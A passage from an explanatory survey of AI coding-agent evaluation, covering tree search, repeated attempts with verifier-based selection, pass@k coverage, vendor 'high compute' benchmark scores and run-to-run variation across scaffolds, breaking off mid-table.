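*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to GitHub issues. Its formula adds a bonus for states near the start of the task and a penalty for states deep in the tree. The table compares its main result with those of the other two studies. "Resampling" means running the agent several times without search and choosing one result.

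| Study | Benchmark and model | One run | Resampling | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | WebShop, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 32% (30 runs) | 38% |
| Zhou and colleagues | HotPotQA, GPT-3.5 | 32% | 42% (250 runs) | 63% |
| Koh and colleagues | VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | – | 26.4% |
| Koh and colleagues | 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o | 24.5% | 30% (7 runs) | 37.0% |
| Antoniades and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o | 25.7% | – | 31.0% |

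Zhou and colleagues used only 50 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, so the search's lead over resampling amounts to three tasks. The search also tried five actions at each step, so its 30 rounds probably took more compute than 30 plain runs.

The larger gain on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, depended on feedback from the environment about whether each answer was correct. Someone who needs the answer could not give the agent that feedback.

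Zhou and colleagues also tested short programming problems from HumanEval, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 56.9% to 83.8%. The search could generate up to 40 programs per problem and run them against tests the model had written. The main comparison did not include using the same tests to choose the best of 40 independently generated programs, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the tree.

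Koh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same scoring model to choose among complete runs. The score levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. A small search that used about as much compute as five runs reached 32.0%, a lead of only about four tasks out of 200. The 37.0% came from a search with four times the small search's budget, but additional complete runs would probably not have matched it, since their score had stopped rising.

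Search also made up for a strict limit on actions. GPT-4o scored 26.4% on the full benchmark with search and at most 5 actions, compared with 19.8% without search and with 30 actions.

SWE-Search raised the scores of five models by 4.0 to 6.7 points, but it could take up to 100 search steps and choose among five finished patches, while the baseline was a single run. Without a comparison to repeated baseline runs using the same amount of compute, it is unclear whether the tree search or the extra attempts produced the gain. The paper reports an average improvement of 23%, but it divides each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the baseline score, as is usual, gives about 30%.

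### Going back to an earlier state

Search needs a way to undo actions. In a question-answering task, the scaffold can cut the conversation back to an earlier point. A coding agent also changes files, installs software and starts programs. If the scaffold rewinds only the conversation, the model may treat a file as unchanged when an abandoned search branch has already edited it.

SWE-Search saves versions of the code in a tree, much as Git does, so it can restore the files but not everything else a command can change. Koh and colleagues reset the website and repeat all the actions that led to the chosen state. This is slow, and it works only if the same actions always have the same effect.

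*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) argues that saving and replaying are both unreliable for the containers used in SWE-bench. The standard tool for saving a running container can lose shared memory or the connections between programs. Replaying repeats slow steps such as compiling, and the results can differ because of timing or outside systems.

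One tested method never has to return to an earlier state because it scores actions before executing them. At each step, the model proposes several actions, a second model trained on 80,000 earlier runs scores them, and the scaffold executes only the highest-scoring one. METR's Triframe scaffold also has a model rate several proposed actions before executing one.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a scoring model to choose each action raised GPT-4o in SWE-agent from 22.0% to 29.2%. Using the same scoring model to choose among five complete runs gave 34.0%, and combining both methods gave 40.0%. Each method alone raised a Qwen model that the team had trained from 22.8% to about 32%. Scoring single actions probably takes much less computation, because the model processes the long history once per step and writes only a few extra replies.

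Better tools for saving the environment's state have since appeared. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives each branch its own process and its own layer of file changes, so the scaffold can undo one branch without affecting the others. *SPROUT* (2026) saves a restorable state after every tool call and uses these states to resume failed attempts during training. However, DeltaBox cannot reverse a change to a remote database, and no scaffold can easily undo an order placed with a real shop. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions during search.

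These difficulties may help explain why few coding agents use tree search. *Inside the Scaffold* examines 13 coding agents and describes tree search in DARS-Agent, which explores one branch in depth before trying another, and in Moatless Tools, the framework behind SWE-Search.

### Estimating progress

Search also depends on a good estimate of which states are promising. On Koh and colleagues' 200 tasks, search scored 28.5% when GPT-4o judged each state once and 37.0% when the scaffold averaged 20 judgements. With the benchmark's own grader as the judge, it scored 43.5%. Zhou and colleagues' result on HotPotQA fell from 63% to 37% when the model no longer scored the states.

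The estimate is harder to get right for code because a patch can pass the existing tests and still fail the hidden ones. In SWE-Search, the scoring model picked a correct patch in 73% of the cases where the search had found one. A debate between several model calls, with another call as judge, raised this to 84%. The scoring model often gave low marks to useful steps, such as finding the right file, before it had separate scoring instructions for searching, planning and editing.

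Search can do much better when a program measures progress directly. *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026) compares two methods on 57 protein-design tasks with the same automatic evaluator. As the budget grew from 5 to 100 search steps, Monte Carlo tree search improved from 56% to 88%, while a greedy method that keeps refining a single design improved from 47% to 63%.

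### Search at equal cost

Machine-learning engineering should suit search well. Each node can be a complete program that runs from scratch, so the scaffold has nothing to undo. The program also reports a validation score, which measures how well its model does on data held back from training.

*AIDE* (2025) introduced a widely used scaffold of this kind. As *MLE-World* (2026) explains, AIDE writes a few initial programs, repairs those that crash, and otherwise makes one change at a time to the program with the best validation score. At the end, it submits the best one. Each new version requires a full run of the program, which can take hours.

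More elaborate search has added little to this design. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary methods brought only marginal gains when these methods changed programs in the same ways as AIDE. The validation score could also mislead the search, because programs that scored well on it did not always do well on the final test.

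Brilliantov and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a modern coding agent. They compared four methods, giving each 24 hours per task with GLM 5.2 on the same hardware. One method always continued from the latest program, another continued from the best, and a third used a formula similar to UCT. The fourth made independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score. No method was significantly better than another. The largest difference was between the UCT-like method and independent attempts. The UCT-like method scored 2.7 percentile points higher on the competition leaderboards, but the 95% interval for this difference was −1.4 to +6.6.

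A single agent session that lasted the full 24 hours won medals more often than all four. It was also better at choosing what to submit. On average, its submissions ranked 1.9 percentile points below the best it had produced, compared with 6.8 points for independent attempts.

The team then compared the single session with four published scaffolds, including ScienceFlow and the tree-search system MLEvolve. The session matched or beat all of them with every frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve averaged higher than the session, but the difference could be due to chance.

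Other studies are more favourable to search. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5 improved the training of a small language model more with evolutionary search, which builds new ideas on earlier results, than with the same number of independent samples. *FML-bench* (2025) found that agents that explored more varied ideas did better on eight machine-learning research problems. But the later *FML-bench* (2026) found no such link, and a simple greedy method nearly matched the best tree-search agent.

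The later study suggests that greedy methods work well when many changes bring some improvement, and that broader search helps when improvements are rare. An agent that searched more broadly only when progress stalled outperformed the six others tested.

Search cannot improve the score on a problem that the first attempt already solves. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026), the first answer was correct for 124 of 216 chemistry problems. Two search rules scored 89.8% and 90.4% overall.

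Strong models may also do much of the searching themselves. In the single sessions that Brilliantov and colleagues examined, the agent reused files from earlier attempts and alternated between trying unusual techniques and refining what already worked. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a scaffold built around this ability, in which the model itself opens a branch for each small job, such as reproducing one bug, and closes it once it has the result.

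## What do repeated attempts and selection add?

Running an agent several times on each task and submitting the most promising result added 2 to 13 points to pass rates in experiments from 2025 and 2026. The attempts often include a correct solution that the scaffold fails to submit, because it has to choose without access to the benchmark's hidden tests.

### Coverage

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. No method of choosing among the k attempts can score higher than their coverage.

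To estimate coverage, researchers usually run n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. If someone drew k of those n attempts at random, the chance of drawing only failures would be C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k attempts from n. Coverage is therefore

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Suppose an agent solves a task in 2 of 5 attempts. Of the 10 possible pairs of attempts, 7 include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 for this task is 70%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 64%. It is too low on average because it effectively allows the same attempt to be picked twice. The first method is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the experiment.

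How fast coverage grows depends on how success rates vary across tasks, as well as on the overall pass rate. If every task has a 40% chance of success, eight independent attempts cover 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, of the tasks. If half the tasks have an 80% chance and the other half have none, the pass rate is still 40%, but coverage cannot exceed 50%. Two attempts already reach 48%, and the remaining six add only about 2 percentage points.

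Real tasks also differ widely in difficulty. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a set of five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so the choice of attempt mattered on only 36. If every task had been equally hard, 50 tasks with five passes would imply a success rate of about 89% per attempt, and at that rate all five attempts at a task would almost never fail.

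### Large Language Monkeys

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment on repeated attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, running in the Moatless Tools scaffold, attempted each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. Each attempt was a complete agent run.

Coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, was 15.9% with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. If every task had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have covered 58%, slightly more than 250 attempts actually did.

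Coverage rose by about 5 points each time the number of attempts doubled. Brown and colleagues modelled such curves as

coverage ≈ exp(a · kᵇ)

where a and b are fitted to the data. Both are negative here, so coverage keeps rising but each extra attempt adds less. A curve through the first and last points has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21, and it predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%.

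The comparison with the 43% system is unfair because only the hidden tests, which someone fixing a new bug would not have, could identify which of the 250 patches were correct. The same problem affects the finding that five DeepSeek attempts solved more tasks than one attempt by GPT-4o (24.0%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%), at under a third of the price.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong patch will pass by luck. On 34 of the 300 tasks, the same patch could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. Brown and colleagues found similar results when they excluded those tasks.

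*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the remaining 266 tasks and estimated that the share of unsolved tasks falls in proportion to k^−0.12, where k is the number of attempts. At that rate, doubling the number of attempts solves only about 8% of the unsolved tasks, and solving half of them takes over 300 times as many attempts.

Choosing a correct solution turned out to be a bigger obstacle than producing one. On a set of maths problems, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from their selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Much of the later work has therefore tried to improve selection.

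### Ways to choose an attempt

A verifier is a test, program or model that picks one attempt out of several without seeing the hidden tests. The simplest verifier runs the project's existing tests and discards any patch that breaks them. This catches new bugs, but it doesn't show whether the patch fixes the original one. Django's tests passed while its username bug was still there, so a patch that changed nothing would also pass.

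A model can also write new tests from the issue description, as in Agentless. These tests check for the bug itself, but the model may misread the issue or test too little. The Django bug is in two validators, so a patch that fixes only one of them would pass a generated test that covers only that one.

Majority choice needs no tests, because the scaffold submits the answer that most attempts agree on. This works well when the answer is a number. Correct patches can differ in their text, so the scaffold first has to ignore differences such as spacing, or group the patches by what they do. Majority choice also can't find a rare correct solution, since one correct attempt out of twenty loses the vote.

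A reward model learns from earlier attempts with known results, then scores each new attempt. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes using one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Claude's GPQA score reached 84.8% with 256 samples per question and kept improving beyond the limits of majority choice. The reward model in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a full test report for each patch instead of only a number.

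A model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads and rates the attempts, with no special training. Judges that give whole-number scores often can't separate two attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.7% of such comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ended in a tie. The paper's method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another 55% and 45%. An ordinary judge would rate both 4, but the averages are 4.40 and 4.45, so the second attempt wins.

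One example compares two attempts to speed up a database query without changing its result. Only the correct attempt checked its output against the original query's on the real database. A judge using a five-point scale rated the two attempts equal in 88 of 100 evaluations. With averaging and a 20-point scale, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and lower 23 times. Across many pairs of attempts, the best version of the method ranked the correct one higher 78.3% of the time.

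Hybrid verifiers combine several of these methods. Sun and colleagues' system uses language models to list the task's requirements, plan checks and run them on the files each attempt left. The model that lists the requirements does not receive the agent's own account, so that account cannot lead it to set an easier goal. A fixed program then turns the results into a verdict.

### How wrong choices limit the gain

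A task counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct and the scaffold submits a correct one. The final score is therefore

score = coverage × q

where q is the chance of submitting a correct attempt on a task that has one. Even a random choice can have a fairly high q. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B covered 51.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and picking one at random solved 22.6%. Random choice thus had a q of 44%.

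False positives, wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, can stop the score from rising however many attempts the agent makes. For example, an agent might solve a task in 10% of attempts, while the verifier accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 20% of the wrong ones. The scaffold submits one of the accepted attempts at random, or any attempt if the verifier rejects them all.

Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 9 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. Only a third of the accepted attempts are correct, so the chance of submitting a correct one levels off at 33%. If the verifier accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, the limit would be 67%. In general, the limit is

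p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the chance that an attempt is correct, and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong attempts that the verifier accepts.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | Correct submission, f = 20% | Correct submission, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 24% | 30% |
| 8 | 57% | 31% | 46% |
| 32 | 97% | 33% | 66% |

With the weaker verifier, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 quadruples their cost but adds only about 3 points. Reducing false positives from 20% to 5% adds 15 points with 8 attempts.

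The example assumes that the verifier's errors are independent. In practice, a model may make the same mistake in many attempts, and a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it each time. In that case, checking every attempt again helps little.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

| Study | Benchmark and attempts | One attempt | Selected | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-World* | SWE-bench Verified, 8 by a 32B model | 55.0% | 68.2% | – |
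| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 1 by each of 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5 per task | – | 89.9% | 96.6% |

Kwok and colleagues say their method recovers a large portion of the possible gain. It added 3.4 of a possible 9.0 points (38%) on Terminal-Bench and 2.1 of a possible 8.3 points (25%) on SWE-bench Verified.

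The SWE-bench gain is also smaller when compared with the best single model. The three attempts came from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and the 76.1% is their average. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scores 76.8%, so running two more models and a judge added only 1.4 points, or seven tasks.

The gain in *SWE-World* is much larger, and most of it depends on the verifier. On the same eight attempts, two older trained verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. One stopped improving after about five attempts, and the other fluctuated after three. This can happen because the verifier could mistake each extra wrong attempt for a correct one. The newer verifier predicts a test report from what the paper calls the evaluation context, and someone fixing a new bug might not have all of it.

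*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports smaller gains with open-source verifiers and 32 attempts. This setup added up to 7.9 points for the smaller models and 4.5 for the 32B model, but scores remained well below the best possible.

Sun and colleagues compared their system with Kwok and colleagues' method on the same recorded attempts. With the same model as verifier, their system succeeded on 80 of the 89 tasks and Kwok and colleagues' method on 74. The strongest published version of that method, which used a different model, reached about 78. Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a passing attempt was among those tied for first place. A real scaffold would have to submit one of the tied attempts and might pick one that fails, so the lead of about two tasks over the strongest version may not be real.

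Their system's six errors had varied causes. On two tasks, it accepted a failed attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had produced. On two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only attempt that passed. On the last two, it could not run the decisive check, for example because the check required an image-recognition model.

Benchmarks can also accept wrong solutions. One Terminal-Bench task is to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. The official tests check correctness on only one random matrix of each size. One attempt passed them, but Sun and colleagues' system found a 2×2 matrix for which the program gave a wrong answer. A verifier that correctly rejects such an attempt can lose credit for doing so.

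### The two scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Beside a model's ordinary score, AI companies sometimes publish one obtained by selecting among several attempts, often labeled "high compute". Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, described the model as state of the art on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 62.3% with one attempt per task and 70.3% with a custom scaffold.

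That scaffold worked as follows:

1. It ran several attempts at each task in parallel.
2. It discarded patches that broke the visible tests in the repository.
3. It scored the remaining patches with a trained model and submitted the best one.

Part of the 8-point gap arises because the higher score covers only 489 of the 500 tasks. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, an article on the two models, reports that the model scored 63.7% on those 489 tasks without the custom scaffold. Both 63.7% of 489 and 62.3% of 500 come to about 311 tasks, so the lower score probably counted the 11 missing tasks as failures. Repeated attempts and selection therefore added 6.6 points, and the change in tasks added 1.4.

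The choice of score affects comparisons with other models. SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the 62.3% score with 49.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a lead of 13 points. With the 70.3% score, which relied on parallel attempts and selection, the lead would have been 21 points. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers*, a page for potential customers, gives 70.3% as the model's score. But according to Anthropic's post on extended thinking, the model available to customers did not include parallel attempts with selection.

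Anthropic continued to report both kinds of score for later models. The single-attempt scores for Claude 4 below come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, and the selected scores come from CalcSnippets, a website that summarised the launch.

| Model | One attempt | Selected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 489 tasks | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
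| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lower score is an average over ten trials on all 500 tasks. Anthropic says the selection used no information from the hidden tests, but describes the number of attempts only as "multiple". Without that number or the coverage, outsiders can't tell how much of the possible gain the company's scoring model captured.

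### Which retries the rules allow

The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts systems that choose among several attempts. If a system used the hidden tests to choose, its score would measure coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, and would not be comparable with the other entries.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard requires five attempts per task to average out chance, and a team may not submit only the best. A scaffold could still try several solutions within each attempt if they all fit the task's time limit. Kwok and colleagues instead used five complete attempts to produce each answer. They present their 86.5% as a new record, ahead of entries such as 84.7% for GPT-5.5 in another scaffold, but the answers in those entries were not chosen from five complete attempts.

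Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 2 million new tokens and 20 million tokens reread from a cache. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its current work at the next turn. Models rarely reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop, so they have plenty of tokens to correct their mistakes.

Researchers also differ on when to rerun a failed attempt. In one of their experiments, Sun and colleagues reran attempts that ended because the model's provider failed or the model refused the task, but Li and colleagues counted dropped connections as failures. Rerunning an attempt after a refusal gives the model a second chance at the task, which can raise its score.

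### Repairs within one attempt

An agent can also write several patches in a single run, which still counts as one attempt. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script to reproduce a bug, edited the code and reran the script to check the fix, all in 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 turns, and the model sometimes tried several solutions before submitting one.

When an agent repairs a failed attempt, it keeps what it has learned, such as the location of the bug and the error from the last test. It also keeps its mistaken assumptions and any damage to its files. If it instead starts the whole task again with a clean copy of the code and an empty history, it is more likely to take a different approach, but it has to find the right file again.

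Some methods fall between the two. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier attempts instead of always starting from scratch, which cut the cost of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified by up to 17.4%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) compares possible actions during a run, much like the search methods in the previous section.

A verifier can help with repairs as well as selection. Sun and colleagues connected theirs to Codex CLI, and the agent reported its claims as it worked. The verifier sent back any claim it could disprove, along with a counterexample. If the agent tried to stop before the verifier had approved its final answer, the scaffold sent it back to work, up to three times for each final claim.

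| Benchmark | Codex CLI alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Each version of the agent ran only once per task. On Terminal-Bench, the agent passed 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05). Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not test whether several ordinary attempts would have gained as much in the same time.

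## How large are the gaps under equal conditions?

When one team runs the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, the scores usually differ by less than 10 points. The difference between established coding scaffolds is often no larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Gaps above 20 points also occur, mostly with particular pairings of model and scaffold.

### Comparisons with large gaps

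Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose scaffolds, such as OpenClaw, on Claw-SWE-Bench, their set of 350 GitHub issues. These scaffolds are also meant for everyday tasks such as office work and web browsing. Each scaffold ran three times with each of three models. Every run had the same task prompt, an hour per task and no internet access.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Gap without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness |
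|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 | 5.6 |

Hermes Agent scored highest with every model, and GenericAgent scored lowest. Meta-Harness, a version of GenericAgent that an automated search had improved using the test tasks, came second to last each time. Without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, the gaps are roughly half as large. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but gaps of 10 points or more over three runs of 350 tasks are too large to be chance.

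Harness-Bench, the set of realistic work tasks mentioned earlier, covers more models but has only one run of each model and scaffold pairing. Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks. An agent earns credit for each part of a task it completes, but gets none for the task if it breaks a safety rule. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

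Gaps were sometimes larger when only fully completed tasks counted, a measure closer to a pass rate. GLM-5.3 completed 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, although its average scores in the two were less than 2 points apart.

Two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, account for much of the spread in Harness-Bench. The other five all averaged between 65.3 and 66.3 overall. Leaving out Goose and Nanobot lowers the median gap per model from 7.0 to 3.8 points. This drop shows how much the gap depends on which scaffolds a study includes, but 3.8 is not a better estimate, because removing the weakest entries always narrows a range.

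*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model answered every question three times in each of three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles. Starace published predictions and an analysis plan before collecting data.

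Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model on the easier questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 23. On the harder questions, the gaps ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku.

The study's headline figure is a larger gap of 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. This figure excludes runs that a software fault stopped, mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. On the easier questions, excluding them instead shrinks Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

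The scaffolds also had different tools, contrary to the plan. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct was Opus's weakest scaffold on the harder questions, so some of the 28 points may come from the search tool rather than from planning or review.

### Comparisons with small gaps

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of the same type as Terminal-Bench. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% to 50% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% to 46%. The largest difference was with MiniMax, where Goose scored 8 points lower than OpenCode, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points lower.

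Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds the same four written guides and nearly the same system prompt, which probably made them more alike than they normally are. The experiment therefore mostly compares the remaining parts, such as tools and context handling.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested many developers' assumption that a model does best in its own vendor's scaffold. It used 80 tasks, most of them from private company code and the rest from programming contests held after the models were trained. Each model ran twice in its vendor's scaffold and twice in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with any provider.

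| Model | Vendor's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

These intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. Arjmandi expected the final design to detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The results may also differ from those on a random sample of the same work, because the final 80 tasks included all 24 on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in a first pass over 256 tasks.

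The small average gap for Opus may also combine two larger gaps in opposite directions. On the 61 company tasks, the vendor's scaffold was 9.0 points behind, but on the 19 contest tasks it was 23.7 points ahead. A test that shuffled the task labels gave p = 0.003 for this contrast. But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, and 19 tasks are very few, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

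Dan and colleagues, who repaired SWE-Bench Pro, used a much larger set of 642 tasks. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, PI and OpenCode, once per task in each scaffold.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | PI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, a 1.7-point gap between PI and OpenCode with Kimi K3. Inkling scored 5.8 points lower in PI than in mini-SWE-agent (95% interval 2.9 to 8.6) and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode (4.7 to 10.2).

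Dan and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. About 65% was variation between runs on the same task. These shares depend on the benchmark. When every system solves at least 84% of the tasks, scores can't differ much between models or between scaffolds.

Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark from 2026, also has smaller gaps between scaffolds than between models. According to Liu and Han, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. The second range is 3.4 times the first. If scores were normally distributed, comparing twelve entries instead of five would explain a ratio of only about 1.4. Most of the figures come from single runs without intervals.

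More elaborate scaffolds can also lower scores. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models attempted 58 chains of successive coding requests in mini-SWE-agent, Codex CLI, OpenHands and PI. The other three scaffolds scored significantly lower than mini-SWE-agent in five of twelve comparisons and significantly higher in none. But each model's three comparisons share a single mini-SWE-agent run, so one lucky run could have made all three other scaffolds look worse for that model.

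### How much scores vary by chance

Rerunning the same configuration can change its score by several points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this by running three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's replies are. Each of the twelve configurations ran ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

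The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same configuration would differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. At that setting, the model should always pick the most likely next token, but small rounding differences can still change its choice. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then took a different route through the task.

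Chance cannot explain every gap, though. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% in the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a scaffold used to train a different model. The worst of the ten runs in the minimal scaffold scored almost 25 points higher than the best run in R2E-Gym.

A stable overall score can hide many changes on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 test items. The model passed 15 items and failed one in every run, but its results on the other 16 varied between runs. The overall quality score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100.

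The number of changed outcomes also determines how much the total varies. Suppose two runs of the same configuration disagree on a share f of N tasks. If tasks are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

√(f / N)

When f is 13%, this is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445, so two identical configurations could differ by 10 points on the smaller set and 3 on the larger.

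Hardware can add to these differences. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that, with the same model and scaffold, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources. Under a tight limit, a brief peak in memory use can shut down the container and end the run.

Stopping an experiment early can also bias its scores. A spending limit halted Arjmandi's study when only 454 of the eventual 792 runs had been graded. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about 5 points higher at that point than at the end, perhaps because slow runs on hard tasks were still missing.

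### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han measured whether changing the scaffold matters more than rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with the agents cut off from the internet. Every model had at least one rerun, and five had reruns in all three scaffolds.

They drew two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first has the 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take a programmer more than an hour. The second has 447 of the remaining tasks, of which about 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the first set, and four also attempted the second.

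Their main measure is the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hard tasks, the medians were:

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

The larger set showed the same pattern. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rerunning the same scaffold changed 6% to 8% of outcomes, and switching to a different scaffold changed 7% to 8%.

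The agents also tended to change the same files. Liu and Han compared which source files two runs had changed, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same files. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for runs in different scaffolds and 0.74 for runs with different models. Most of these fixes involve a single file, so even different models often edit the same one.

No scaffold seemed to have its own set of tasks that it reliably solved. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of the two rounds of runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7.

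Average scores were also close. Across the seven models on the hard tasks, Claude Code scored 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 points higher than OpenCode, and neither difference was statistically significant. The larger set gives more precise estimates. Where the table shows two scores, the second is from a rerun.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
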